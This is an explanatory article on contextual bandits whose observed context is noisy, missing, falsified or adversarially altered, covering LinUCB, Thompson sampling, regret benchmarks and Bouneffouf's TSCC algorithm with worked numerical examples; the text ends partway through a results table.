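# Learning with Corrupted Context in Contextual Bandits

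## What is a contextual bandit, and how can its context be wrong?

A contextual bandit is a mathematical model of repeated decisions. In each round, a learner sees some information about the situation, called the context, then picks one of several actions and finds out how well that action turned out. The model grew out of the multi-armed bandit, which is named after a gambler at a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, and researchers still call the actions arms. They apply the model to news recommendation, online advertising, clinical trials, tutoring software and health apps. In practice, the context is often noisy, incomplete or false, while the outcome still depends on the true situation. Researchers study how much a learner loses when the context is corrupted and how it can limit the loss.

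### One round, and why the learner must explore

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, set out the protocol for Yahoo's front page. When a visitor arrives, the learner receives a feature vector for each candidate article, which is a list of numbers describing both the visitor and the article. The learner shows one article, observes a reward of 1 for a click or 0 for no click, and records the features, the article shown and the reward. It does not observe what the visitor would have done with the other articles. In a replay of more than 33 million logged events, their algorithm drew 12.5% more clicks than a context-free bandit, which ignores features and estimates one average reward per article.

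Because only the chosen arm yields a reward, the learner has to try arms that look inferior. Suppose there are two arms and no features. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and arm B with probability 0.6, but the learner does not know this. It tries each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A gives a reward and B does not. A learner that always takes the arm with the higher average so far will then play A forever, because A's average stays above zero while B's stays at zero. Over 10,000 rounds, it will get about 2,000 fewer clicks in expectation than if it had always played B. To avoid this, the learner has to play the arm that looks worse in some rounds, and the difficulty is doing so no more often than necessary.

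Features make this harder because the best arm now differs from one visitor to the next. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Zhou, 2015) derives a guarantee for running a separate bandit for each distinct context, but the guarantee worsens with the square root of the number of contexts. A context made of continuous measurements may also never occur twice. The learner therefore needs a model that applies what it learned from one visitor to others.

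### The linear model, LinUCB and Thompson sampling

Most of the theory assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r = θᵀx + η

Here x is the chosen arm's feature vector, with d entries, and θ is a fixed, unknown list of d weights. The product θᵀx multiplies each feature by its weight and sums the results, and η is random noise with mean zero. Some papers use one feature vector for the whole situation and give each arm its own weights. That version is a special case of the formula above, in which each arm's x is a longer vector with the shared features in that arm's own block and zeros elsewhere.

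The learner estimates θ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. Summing over all past rounds, it computes

V = λI + Σ xxᵀ  and  θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ xr

where I is the identity matrix and the constant λ > 0 sets the penalty. The matrix V is a running tally of the feature combinations that the learner has tried so far. It also determines how far to trust a prediction. With high probability the predicted reward θ̂ᵀx lies within

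β √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

of the true expected reward. This is the confidence width. If the features do nothing more than mark which arm the learner played, the width reduces to β/√(λ + n), where n is the number of times it has played that arm. With richer features, the width is small for any x that resembles what the learner has often tried and large for anything unfamiliar. When features and weights have length at most 1, one valid choice for the multiplier is β = σ√(d log((1 + t/λ)/δ)) + √λ, where t is the round, σ measures the reward noise and δ is the probability of failure that one is willing to accept.

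The derivation of this width that Li and colleagues used treats past records as independent, but each choice depends on earlier rewards. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári noted that several earlier papers had made this mistake, and proved a width that holds for adaptively gathered data in all rounds at once. Their proof requires the noise η to average zero given the recorded features, a condition that a corrupted context can break.

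LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues proposed, picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate:

θ̂ᵀx + β √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

LinUCB can choose an arm because its estimated reward is high or because the learner knows little about it. In the slot machine example, suppose λ and β are both 1. After ten plays, with its estimate near 0.4, arm A scores 0.4 + 1/√11, or about 0.70. Arm B, after its single failure, scores 0 + 1/√2, or about 0.71. LinUCB therefore tries B again, whereas the greedy learner would keep playing A.

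Thompson sampling instead explores through random draws. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) analyses a linear version, in which the learner draws a weight vector θ̃ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance v²V⁻¹, then plays the arm with the highest θ̃ᵀx. Where data are scarce, the draws vary a lot, so the learner sometimes plays uncertain arms. As data accumulate, the draws concentrate around θ̂. The normal distribution is used only to generate the draws, and the paper's guarantee also covers rewards that follow other distributions, provided that extreme values are rare enough.

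### Regret, and what a rate means

Regret is the expected reward that the learner loses over all T rounds compared with a stated benchmark. In the ordinary setting the benchmark knows θ and sees the same features as the learner, so

R(T) = Σₜ (θᵀx for the best arm in round t − θᵀx for the chosen arm)

The definition uses expected rewards, so the learner is not penalized for unlucky noise in the rewards. If the context can be wrong, the definition must also specify whether the benchmark uses the true features or the ones given to the learner.

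Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues require at minimum that R(T)/T tend to zero, which means that regret is sublinear, or grows more slowly than T. The greedy learner above does not meet this requirement, because in its unlucky runs it loses 0.2 per round forever. LinUCB does, with regret of order d√T up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten features and 10,000 rounds give a regret of about 1,000, or 0.1 per round. After a million rounds, the regret is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round. Doubling the number of features doubles the regret, as does quadrupling the number of rounds.

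Much of the theory of corrupted contexts repairs one step in the short argument behind this rate. Suppose the confidence widths hold. The best arm's true reward is then no higher than its optimistic estimate, which is no higher than the optimistic estimate of the arm LinUCB chose. That last estimate exceeds the chosen arm's true reward by at most two widths, so the regret in each round is at most two widths, or 2β√(xᵀV⁻¹x). By a result from linear algebra, the sum of the terms xᵀV⁻¹x over all rounds grows only like d log T, because every play shrinks the uncertainty about similar plays. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square roots of those terms then sum to at most about √(dT). The multiplier β contributes another √d, so total regret is at most about d√T.

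Agrawal and Goyal cite a lower bound showing that no algorithm can beat the d√T rate in the worst case when the number of arms is unlimited. Their own bound for Thompson sampling was larger by a factor of √d, but Thompson sampling is easier to compute. The learner only has to maximise a linear function, while finding the optimistic choice can be NP-hard when the arms form a large continuous set. The d√T rate is still the point of comparison. In *Learning with Incomplete Context*, Yan, Zhang and Guo (2025) prove a bound with d√T as its first term and a second term for the added regret from missing features.

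### How a context goes wrong

The true context x is the set of features that determine the reward, and the observed context x̃ is the set of features the learner receives. The context is corrupted whenever the two differ, whatever the cause. An observed context can also be uninformative, meaning that it doesn't help the learner identify the best arm. These properties are separate. A slightly noisy reading is corrupted but still useful, while an accurate record of a visitor's shoe size is probably no help in choosing a news article.

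Random measurement error is the case closest to classical statistics. Guo, Xu and Murphy (2023), in *Online learning in bandits with predicted context*, model it as

x̃ = x + ε

where the error ε has mean zero and a variance that the learner knows or can estimate. Their motivating case is Sense2Stop, a trial of a phone app for people giving up smoking. Battalio, Conroy and colleagues (2021), in *Sense2Stop*, describe how it works. Participants wear a chest band that records heart activity and breathing, and every minute a program on the phone turns the signals into a likelihood of stress between 0 and 1. The trial itself assigned its stress-management prompts with preset probabilities, but a bandit that learned when to send them would take this score as its context.

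The score is far from exact. In three earlier field studies, the program's median F1 score against people's own reports of stress was between 0.65 and 0.72. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The reports are themselves an imperfect standard. The case also fits the formula only loosely. If the true context is coded 1 for stressed and 0 for calm, a score between 0 and 1 can err only downwards when the person is stressed and only upwards when the person is calm, so its error cannot average zero in both states. Exercise adds a bias because it produces the same bodily signs as stress, so the trial's designers excluded episodes in which physical activity or poor sensor contact took up more than half of the minutes.

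In other settings the context is right most of the time and now and then has little to do with the person in question. Bouneffouf (2020), in *Online learning with Corrupted context*, writes this as

x̃ = ψ(x) with probability p, and x̃ = x otherwise

where the learner does not know the function ψ and cannot undo it. One of his examples is a shared account: the recommender loads the profile of the usual user while the user's brother sits at the screen. In another, a doctor orders a blood test and a fault in the machine produces wrong results. Neither error need look like one, since the profile belongs to a real person and the blood values may be quite ordinary. Read literally, the formula allows a ψ that merely relabels the contexts and so preserves all the information in them. *A New Bandit Setting Balancing Information from State Evolution and Corrupted Context* (2020) closes this gap by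 requiring that a replaced context carry no information for learning how contexts relate to rewards. Bouneffouf's experiments fit that stricter reading, since he corrupted the data by adding contexts with random values.

Features can also be missing, and then something has to stand in for them. The crudest stand-in is zero. *High dimensional stochastic linear contextual bandit with missing covariates* (2022) uses the model x̃ = x ⊙ u, which multiplies each feature by 1 if it arrived and by 0 if it did not. A zero is itself a guess, though, and often a poor one: a step count of zero looks like a day in bed. Yan and colleagues fill the gap with a prediction instead,

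x̃ = E[x | s]

where s is everything that the learner has observed of the contexts so far, and a model trained beforehand on complete records supplies the expectation. They give two cases. In HeartSteps, a study of an app that encourages physical activity, the system sees step counts and activity levels but not the participant's full physiological state. A tutoring program sees answers to quiz questions but not what the student actually knows. Gaps of this kind can be large. *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data*, a later analysis of Sense2Stop, could use only 45 of the 75 participants, because the others had not produced enough sensor data.

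The error may also be deliberate. In the model of Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who knows the algorithm, the true context and the whole history may change the features before the learner sees them, subject to

Σ ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ C

where the sum runs over all arms and all rounds. C is the corruption budget. Other work measures the budget differently. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) counts the rounds that the adversary touches and lets it replace both context and rewards at will in those rounds. The two measures can diverge widely. An attacker who shifts one arm's features by 0.001 in each of 10,000 rounds spends a budget of only 10 by size but 10,000 by count, so a guarantee stated in one currency says little about the other. As for real cases, the advertising example that Ding and colleagues give,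 in which someone triggers a competitor's adverts and never clicks on them, is an attack on rewards. The corresponding context attack would leave the clicks alone and tamper with the features, say by planting a false browsing history.

Finally, the features may come from someone with a reason to distort them. We can write this as x̃ = s(x), where s is the reporting rule that suits the reporter. Unlike measurement error, this distortion need not average out, and unlike an attacker, the reporter is not trying to do damage and has no budget. The Sense2Stop trial comes close to a real case. Participants reported their own cigarettes, and Battalio and colleagues note that people tend to report too few. Their protocol nevertheless discards any smoking episode that the sensors detect but the participant does not confirm, so under-reporting carries over into the data. Smoking was mainly an outcome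 in the trial, but the smoking record also served as context, because the chance of receiving a prompt depended on whether the participant had already lapsed.

### A genuine reward under the wrong features

Much of the earlier work on robust bandits concerns corrupted rewards, a different problem that is easily confused with corrupted context. In Ding and colleagues' model of a reward attack, the learner sees the correct features but receives r + c instead of the true reward r. When the context is corrupted instead, the learner pairs a true reward with the wrong features. For example, when the brother in the shared account clicks on a cooking article, the click is real, but the learner records it with the features of a sibling who never cooks.

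The difference shows up in the ridge estimate. A false reward enters only the sum Σ xr, so it shifts the estimate by a separate term, V⁻¹ Σ cx, that one can isolate and bound. A false context enters that sum and the matrix V as well, and it also enters the choice of arm in the current round. One can try to convert one problem into the other. With measurement error, as Guo and colleagues point out, the reward equals

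r = θᵀx̃ + (η − θᵀε)

which looks like an ordinary linear model with somewhat more noise. However, the extra noise depends on the recorded features, because the same ε sits inside x̃. The term in brackets therefore no longer averages zero given x̃, and the confidence width loses its guarantee. More data can then make the learner more certain of a wrong value.

A corrupted context leads the learner to make a wrong choice now and may also give it a wrong model later. Suppose that half of a site's profiles belong to sports fans and half to keen cooks, but on a quarter of visits the person using the profile is of the other type. Sports fans click on a sports article with probability 0.6 and on a recipe with probability 0.2, and these probabilities are reversed for cooks. A learner that knows these rates but assumes every profile is correct shows the wrong article on a quarter of visits. It loses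 0.4 expected clicks on each of those visits, or 0.1 per visit on average, and the loss continues even though its model is perfect.

Now suppose the learner has to estimate the rates from its own records. On visits filed under "sports fan", the sports article earns 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The news story earns 0.55, so the learner settles on news. This is a sensible choice while the mix-ups continue, because the sports article really does earn only 0.5 on those visits. Once the site fixes its log-in system and every profile is correct, the sports article earns 0.6 and becomes the best choice for a sports fan. But thousands of old records still hold its estimate at 0.5 with a narrow confidence width, so the learner keeps showing news and loses an average of 0.05 clicks per visit. Because it rarely shows these visitors the sports article, it collects little of the clean data that would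 correct the estimate.

The two harms do not always occur together. A corrupted reward arrives after the choice, so it can only harm the model. Corrupted context can also mislead the choice itself, and the bounds that Ding and colleagues prove for a learner that knows the attack budget reflect this difference. Their bound for attacks on context has one more term than their bound for attacks on rewards, C, which accounts for choosing arms by their altered features. Missing features can harm the choice without harming the model. If they are filled in with the correct conditional average, the unexplained part of the reward averages zero given the filled-in features, and ridge regression still recovers θ under the conditions that Yan and colleagues set out. The learner can still pick the wrong arm when a person's actual features differ from that average.

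## How much reward does a wrong context cost?

In the same problem, a learner with a corrupted context can have linear regret when compared with one policy and sublinear regret when compared with another. Guo and colleagues show that persistent errors can make linear regret unavoidable. Jose and Moothedath (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Stochastic Bandits with Noisy Contexts*, prove regret of order d√T for a learner whose context contains a random error in every round, but they compare the learner with a different policy than Guo and colleagues do.

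### Three benchmarks

Guo and colleagues use the true-context benchmark, which is the best policy that knows the reward model and sees the true context. If all arms share a context x and each arm a has its own weights θₐ, this policy plays

argmaxₐ θₐᵀx

Jose and Moothedath use the same-information benchmark. This policy knows the reward model and the error law but sees only x̃, so it plays

argmaxₐ E[θₐᵀx | x̃]

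Computing the expectation requires knowing how often each true context occurs and how often each one produces a given reading. Jose and Moothedath prefer this benchmark because a learner that sees only noisy contexts generally cannot match a policy that sees the true ones.

The third benchmark is the best context-free arm, meaning the single arm with the highest average reward over all rounds.

Suppose that true contexts and errors come from fixed distributions, independently in each round. The true-context policy then earns at least as much as the same-information policy, which earns at least as much as the best context-free arm, since a policy can always ignore what it sees. Regret against the true-context benchmark also splits exactly into two parts:

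T × (true-context reward per round − same-information reward per round) + regret against the same-information benchmark

The first part is the reward lost to errors in the context, and no amount of learning reduces it. The second is the reward lost because the learner does not know the reward model and the error distribution at the start.

The true-context benchmark is the right one for deciding whether to pay for better measurements. *Bandit Learning with Predicted Context* (Yang and Ren, 2021) uses it to measure the regret of a learner that can ask an outside expert for a more accurate context a limited number of times. The same-information benchmark is better for judging a learning algorithm, because it does not penalize the algorithm for information it never had. Comparison with the best context-free arm shows whether the features are worth using at all.

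The same-information benchmark requires a probability distribution over true contexts. Guo and colleagues treat the contexts as a fixed, unknown sequence, so the expectation above is undefined in their model. The true-context benchmark is still defined.

### A reading with the wrong sign 40% of the time

An example from Guo and colleagues shows how far apart the benchmarks can be. The true context x is 0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. Arm 1 has weight 1 and arm 0 has weight −1, so their expected rewards are x and −x. The learner sees a reading x̃ of 1 or −1, which has the same sign as x with probability 0.6. The errors average zero because when x is 0.2, for example, the mean reading is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

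The true-context policy plays arm 1 when x is positive and arm 0 when x is negative, and earns 0.2 per round. The same-information policy has only the reading. When the reading is 1, x is 0.2 with probability 0.6 and −0.2 with probability 0.4, so arm 1 has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 and arm 0 has −0.04. A reading of −1 reverses these values. The same-information policy therefore plays arm 1 after a reading of 1 and arm 0 after a reading of −1, and earns 0.04 per round, while a fixed arm earns 0.

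Even a learner that knows all these numbers therefore earns 0.16 less per round than the true-context benchmark, or 1,600 less over 10,000 rounds, because it plays the wrong arm 40% of the time and loses 0.4 each time. No algorithm can avoid this loss, because past rounds carry no information about the current context and, given the reading, each arm is wrong with probability at least 0.4. Against the same-information benchmark, average regret can fall to zero, since the learner only has to find out which arm is better for each reading. It also earns up to 400 more over 10,000 rounds than it would by always playing the same arm.

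Now let the sign be wrong with probability q. Following it earns 0.2(1 − 2q) per round and doing the opposite earns 0.2(2q − 1), so the best policy on the observed sign earns

0.2 × |1 − 2q|

The reading is uninformative only when q = 0.5. If the sign is wrong 90% of the time, a policy that reverses it earns 0.16, the same as a policy that follows a sign that is wrong 10% of the time. The learner doesn't need to know q to discover that it should reverse the sign. If it keeps a separate average reward for each arm and reading, the averages will show that arm 0 does better when the reading is positive.

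In this example, the same-information policy picks the same arm as one that applies the true weights to the reading, but the two policies can differ. Suppose each arm has two independent, normally distributed features with mean zero and weight 1. The learner sees the first feature exactly and the second with a normal error that has the same variance as the feature, so the best guess of the second feature is half its reading. If arm A's readings are (0.6, 0) and arm B's are (0, 1), B scores higher under the true weights, 1 to 0.6, but A has the higher expected reward, 0.6 to 0.5. Yun, Nam and colleagues (2017), in *Contextual Multi-armed Bandits under Feature Uncertainty*, found that the best linear rule for noisy features can differ from the true weights. *Contextual Linear Bandits under Noisy Features* (2023) considers features that are both noisy and partly missing, and finds that the best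 rule can be far from the true reward function.

### The extra cost of learning

Errors also make the arms harder to tell apart. The expected rewards of the two arms differ by 0.4 given the true context, but by only 0.08 given a reading that is wrong 40% of the time. The number of observations needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many observations.

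For example, suppose that the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1 and that the learner tries both arms equally until the gap is twice its standard error. With the true context, this takes 50 plays of each arm in each of the two contexts, or 200 rounds. With the noisy reading, it takes about 1,250 plays of each arm for each reading, or 5,000 rounds. Equal trials of both arms earn nothing on average. If the learner then picks the right arm for each reading, it will earn about 1,960 over 10,000 rounds with the true context and about 200 with the noisy reading. With the noisy reading, the learner's regret against the true-context benchmark is 1,800, of which 1,600 comes from the errors in the reading and 200 from learning.

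LinUCB or Thompson sampling would explore more efficiently, but the gap would be just as small. The factor of 25 also assumes that most of the variation in rewards is reward noise. Rewards at a given reading also vary because the true context varies. This adds only about 4% to the variance here, but if the reward noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor would be about 120.

| Chance that the sign is wrong | Best reward per round from the reading | Loss per round against the true context | Gap between the arms, given the reading | Observations needed, relative to no errors |
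|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.9 | 0.16, with the sign reversed | 0.04 | 0.32 | 1.6 |

The last column again assumes that ordinary reward noise dominates.

### When regret against the true context can be sublinear

The impossibility argument extends beyond the case of two readings. Suppose that in every round, given everything the learner has seen, each arm has a probability of at least p of falling short of the best arm by at least g. Then any algorithm's regret against the true-context benchmark is at least pgT over T rounds. Regret can be sublinear only if the share of rounds in which context errors cause such losses shrinks toward zero.

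Sublinear regret can still be possible when the errors leave the best arm unchanged. Yun and colleagues study arms that have separate features but share one set of weights θ. If the same error ε is added to every arm's features, every arm's score shifts by θᵀε and the ranking stays the same. For this case they give an algorithm with regret of order T^(7/8), ignoring factors other than T. If each arm has its own normally distributed error, the ranking changes with positive probability in each round, and no linear rule on the observed features can guarantee sublinear regret, even with the true weights. Yun and colleagues therefore use a weaker benchmark in that case, the best linear rule on the observed features.

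With a shared context and separate weights for each arm, a common error no longer cancels out. Guo and colleagues instead assume, for two arms, that

|(θ₁ − θ₀)ᵀε| ≤ ρ |(θ₁ − θ₀)ᵀx| for some ρ < 1

This condition means that the error may shrink or stretch the observed gap between the arms but never reverse it. Under this and some milder assumptions, their algorithm MEB, which corrects its estimates for the noise, has regret of order T^(2/3) against the true-context benchmark. They also allow the condition to fail occasionally, as long as the expected number of failures over all T rounds is at most one.

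Guo and colleagues expect errors in practice to be small enough, but this is a strong assumption. In their example, the error would have to stay below 0.2 in size, but it is 0.8 or 1.2. The stress scores in Sense2Stop also look too inaccurate to meet the condition if the best action depends on whether the person is stressed.

In one of their simulations, the condition fails because the five features and their errors all follow normal distributions, so an error can be large enough to reverse any gap. The expected rewards of the two arms differ by about 2 on average, and both the learner and the benchmark must play the arm they consider worse a fifth of the time. A learner that knew the true weights and applied them to the noisy features would, by direct calculation, lose about 0.02 per round when the error variance is 0.1, 0.15 when it is 1 and 0.23 when it is 2. MEB lost about 0.03, 0.2 and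 0.4. More than half of its regret in each case would therefore have remained even with perfect estimates of the weights.

Standard algorithms can fail even when context errors leave the best arm unchanged. In another simulation by Guo and colleagues, the errors satisfied the condition in every round, but LinUCB and Thompson sampling still had linear regret because they learned the wrong weights.

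### Adding up the errors

Regret can also be sublinear if the errors are small in total. Consider a learner that knows the weights, each set of which has length at most 1, and picks the arm that looks best under x̃. An error can change the apparent difference between two arms by at most 2‖x̃ − x‖, so the learner loses at most that much in the round. Its total loss is therefore at most

2 Σ ‖x̃ − x‖

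If the error in round t has size 1/√t, the errors sum to about 2√T over T rounds, so the learner loses at most about 400 in reward over 10,000 rounds. Errors might shrink like this if the learner's predictions of the context improve with more data, but they will level off if part of the context cannot be predicted.

The same inequality applies to an attacker with a small corruption budget C. In the two-arm example, suppose the reading is correct unless an attacker changes it. The attacker must move the context by more than 0.2 to reverse the sign, and each reversal reduces the learner's reward by 0.4. A budget of 100 therefore allows fewer than 500 reversals, for a total loss of less than 200. The loss grows more slowly than T if C does.

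A learner that doesn't know the weights also has to estimate them. For Thompson sampling, Yang and Ren proved a regret bound that, as Guo and colleagues restate it, has the order

d√T + √d Σ ‖x̃ − x‖

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual cost of learning and the second reflects choices made with the wrong context. In this setting the learner finds out the exact context after each choice, so its records stay clean and it can still learn the right weights.

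If the errors persist, the second term grows linearly with the number of rounds. With ten features and an average error of 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it grows from about 3,200 after 10,000 rounds to 316,000 after a million, while the first term grows only from 1,000 to 10,000.

A linear upper bound does not prove that regret is linear, though. The sum counts every error, including those that leave the best arm unchanged, and it depends on how the readings are labelled. In the example with readings of 1 and −1, the average error is 0.96, so the sum over 10,000 rounds is 9,600. But a learner that picked the wrong arm every time would lose only 4,000. Relabelling the readings as 0.2 and −0.2 cuts the sum to 1,600 without changing the information they carry.

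Yan and colleagues give a more recent bound for missing features, in which the second term reflects the quality of the pretrained model instead of the raw sum of errors. They also prove lower bounds that nearly match it when contexts are independent across rounds and the missing features satisfy a smoothness condition.

### When only the size of the error is known

The same-information benchmark requires the distribution of the context error, but sometimes a learner knows only that the error is at most Δ. For this case, Yang and Ren (2021), in *Robust Bandit Learning with Imperfect Context*, propose maximising the worst-case reward over all true contexts within Δ of the observed context, or minimising the worst-case regret over the same contexts.

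Maximising worst-case reward and minimising worst-case regret can favour different arms. Suppose two true contexts are possible. Arm A earns 0.3 in both, while arm B earns 0.2 in the first and 0.9 in the second. Arm A has the better worst-case reward, 0.3 against 0.2, but its worst-case regret is 0.6, while arm B's is 0.1. Yang and Ren recommend maximising worst-case reward where a very low reward would be dangerous, and minimising worst-case regret where the main concern is falling far short of the best arm.

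They give an algorithm for each criterion. Both regret bounds include a linear term when the algorithms are compared with a policy that knows the true context. This term equals the bound on the reward a learner using the same criterion would lose even if it already knew the reward function.

A learner that knows only how large the error can be may also be unable to use an informative reading. In the two-arm example, the error can be as large as 1.2, so both true contexts are possible after either reading. Each arm then has a worst-case reward of −0.2 and a worst-case regret of 0.4, so neither criterion favors either arm. A learner that knows the sign is right 60% of the time can earn 0.04 per round on average.

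## What should a learner do when some contexts carry no information?

In Bouneffouf's model, each context is false with probability p, and the learner is not told which ones are false. If it uses every context, it acts on false information in a fraction p of the rounds, but ignoring them all discards the information in the true ones.

When a user's brother sits down at a shared computer, the learner gets no warning that the context is now false. A warning would make the problem much easier, because the learner could use the context when it is good and otherwise play the arm with the best average reward. Yan and colleagues study something close to the problem with warnings. In their model, the set of observed features can change from round to round, and the learner sees which ones it has.

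### Weighing a context by the chance that it is genuine

The best compromise follows from Bayes' rule. The derivation is original here and does not come from Bouneffouf's paper. It assumes that a false context is statistically independent of the true one. Let f be the distribution of true contexts and g the distribution of false ones. The probability that an observed context x̃ is genuine is

w = (1 − p) f(x̃) / [(1 − p) f(x̃) + p g(x̃)]

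If x̃ is genuine, arm a has an expected reward of θₐᵀx̃. If it is false, the learner knows nothing about the current round, and the expected reward is the arm's average over all true contexts, mₐ. Taken together,

expected reward of arm a = w θₐᵀx̃ + (1 − w) mₐ

The policy that picks the arm with the highest value is the same-information benchmark for this problem.

Suppose that the context is genuine with probability w. The estimated rewards given the context are 0.9 for arm A and 0.5 for arm B, and the average rewards over all contexts are 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B. The expected reward is therefore 0.4 + 0.5w for A and 0.7 − 0.2w for B. These are equal at w = 3/7, or about 0.43, so the learner should play A when w is higher and B when it is lower. At w = 0.45 the context is more likely to be false than genuine, but A is still the better choice because its lead when the context is genuine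 (0.4) is larger than B's lead when it is false (0.3).

If false contexts follow the same distribution as true ones, w equals 1 − p for every context. The rule is then a linear function of x̃, with slope wθₐ and intercept (1 − w)mₐ. Both can be estimated by fitting a linear model with an intercept to each arm's records, which doesn't require knowing p or that some contexts are false. If the rounds are independent, the model's prediction errors average zero given x̃, so the usual confidence widths hold and LinUCB has its usual rate of regret against the same-information benchmark. Random noise in the features also shrinks the slope, but here the smaller slope is the right one to use as long as the replacements continue.

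The website with sports fans and cooks fits this description. A quarter of its profiles are wrong, as would happen if the site replaced half of all profiles with random ones, so w is 0.5. The sports article earns 0.6 from sports fans and 0.4 on average, and the rule gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, which matches the site's records.

When false contexts look different from true ones, w varies and the learner can discount suspicious contexts individually. Suppose a blood-testing machine fails 10% of the time, and extreme values make up 2% of genuine results but 40% of false ones. An extreme value is then genuine with probability 0.018/(0.018 + 0.04), or about 0.31, while an ordinary value is genuine with probability 0.94. If the estimates after an extreme value are those in the example with arms A and B, the learner should play B. A learner that used the overall probability of 0.9 for every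 result would play A and lose about 0.08 in expected reward.

The expected reward in this case is linear in the features w x̃ and 1 − w, rather than in x̃. A learner that can estimate w can run LinUCB on those features and learn the weights θₐ and mₐ. One way to estimate w is to compare the live contexts with a set of trusted records. If f is the distribution of trusted contexts and h is the distribution of live ones, then w = (1 − p) f(x̃)/h(x̃), so the learner needs p and the ratio f/h but no examples of false contexts. The ratio is hard to estimate when contexts have many features.

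All of this assumes that false contexts are independent of the true ones. If brothers have similar tastes, for example, one brother's profile is still of some use when it is mistaken for the other's, and the rule gives it too little weight.

Statisticians have long studied a similar problem in record linkage, which joins files about the same people without a common identifier. Linking on age, gender and ZIP code, for example, can attach one person's outcome to another person's features. *Estimation in exponential family Regression based on linked data* (2020) proposes a correction that works only if the mismatches are a small fraction of the sample, and notes that estimation is generally infeasible when the mismatches are arbitrary. *A General Framework for Regression with Mismatched Data Based on Mixture Modeling* (2023) uses mixture models. These statisticians want to estimate the true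 coefficients, but a bandit has an easier task while the errors continue, because it only needs to predict the reward from the context it sees.

### Bouneffouf's three samplers

Bouneffouf's algorithm, TSCC, runs two Thompson samplers side by side. The contextual sampler draws a weight vector θ̃ₐ for each arm and scores the arm by θ̃ₐᵀx̃. The context-free sampler counts each arm's successes and failures and draws a plausible average reward m̃ₐ from a beta distribution. This distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and narrows around the observed success rate as the counts grow.

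A third sampler decides which of the two to trust. It counts the successes and failures of each, draws a success rate for both from beta distributions and sets α to 1 if the contextual sampler has the higher draw and to 0 otherwise. The algorithm then plays

argmaxₐ [α θ̃ₐᵀx̃ + (1 − α) m̃ₐ]

This formula follows the paper's definition of the optimal policy. Bouneffouf's pseudocode instead has θ̃ₐᵀx̃ in both places, so α cancels out and the context-free sampler never affects the choice. The pseudocode also draws the two samplers' scores from normal distributions that it never updates, while the text describes beta distributions. Anyone implementing the algorithm should follow the text.

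The formula looks like the weighted rule, but α is always 0 or 1, and the third sampler's beta draws ignore the current context. A learner can lose reward by switching between two policies instead of mixing their estimates. Suppose three contexts are equally common, false contexts follow the same distribution, and w is 0.25. Arm A averages 0.5 and arm B averages 0.6.

| Observed context | A, if genuine | B, if genuine | A, weighted | B, weighted |
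|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A policy that treats every context as accurate plays A in contexts 1 and 2 and B in context 3, and earns 0.6 per round on average. A policy that ignores the context always plays B and also earns 0.6. The weighted rule plays A only in context 1, where the evidence for A is strongest, and earns about 0.617. Switching between the other two policies without using the current context cannot match this.

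In this example, a contextual sampler trained on the corrupted records would learn the weighted values by itself, because it could estimate a separate average for each context. The third sampler would therefore add little in the long run, though it could still help if the linear model lacks an intercept or if w varies.

It could also help early on, when the contextual sampler still has far more to learn than the context-free one. One of Bouneffouf's datasets, CNAE-9, has 857 features and 9 classes, so the contextual sampler must estimate 7,713 weights, while the context-free sampler estimates nine averages. Ten passes through the data provide only 10,800 rounds.

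### What the theorems leave out

Bouneffouf proves an upper bound on regret that is the sum of a standard bound for contextual Thompson sampling, which grows slightly faster than √T, and a logarithmic term for learning which sampler to use. He also gives a lower bound of order √(dT). Neither bound contains p, so they don't show how regret changes as more contexts become false.

The lower bound comes from the ordinary contextual bandit, but Bouneffouf states it for every corruption probability p from 0 to 1. When p is 1 and the false contexts carry no information, the problem is context-free. The number of features, d, should then not affect regret against a benchmark that has the same information as the learner, but the bound still grows with d.

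The proof of the upper bound also has a gap. To bound the regret from choosing between the samplers, Bouneffouf uses a result for arms with fixed average rewards, but the samplers' average rewards change as they learn.

It is also unclear which policy the upper bound compares the learner with. Bouneffouf writes the optimal policy's α with a time index, which could mean that the policy knows in each round whether the context is genuine. In the three-context example, such a policy would earn 0.8 on average in genuine rounds and 0.6 in the others, or 0.65 overall. The weighted rule earns about 0.033 less per round, and no learner without that knowledge can do better than the weighted rule, so regret against this policy grows linearly. If α* is instead fixed for all rounds, the benchmark is only the better of the two policies, and the weighted rule can beat it.

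### Results on four datasets

Bouneffouf tested TSCC on four classification datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The learner sees an example's features, picks a class and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct. He added contexts with random values to the data and measured the percentage of wrong classifications, averaged over ten passes and four levels of corruption.

| Dataset | Context-free sampler | Context-free learner for changing rewards | Contextual sampler | TSCC |
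|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 70.54 ± 0.30 | 75.27 ± 2.49 | 65.54 ± 4.57 | 63.44 ± 3.75 |
| CNAE-9 | 79.85 ± 0.35 | 82.01 ± 1.39 | 73.47 ± 3.55 | 70.47 ± 1.93 |
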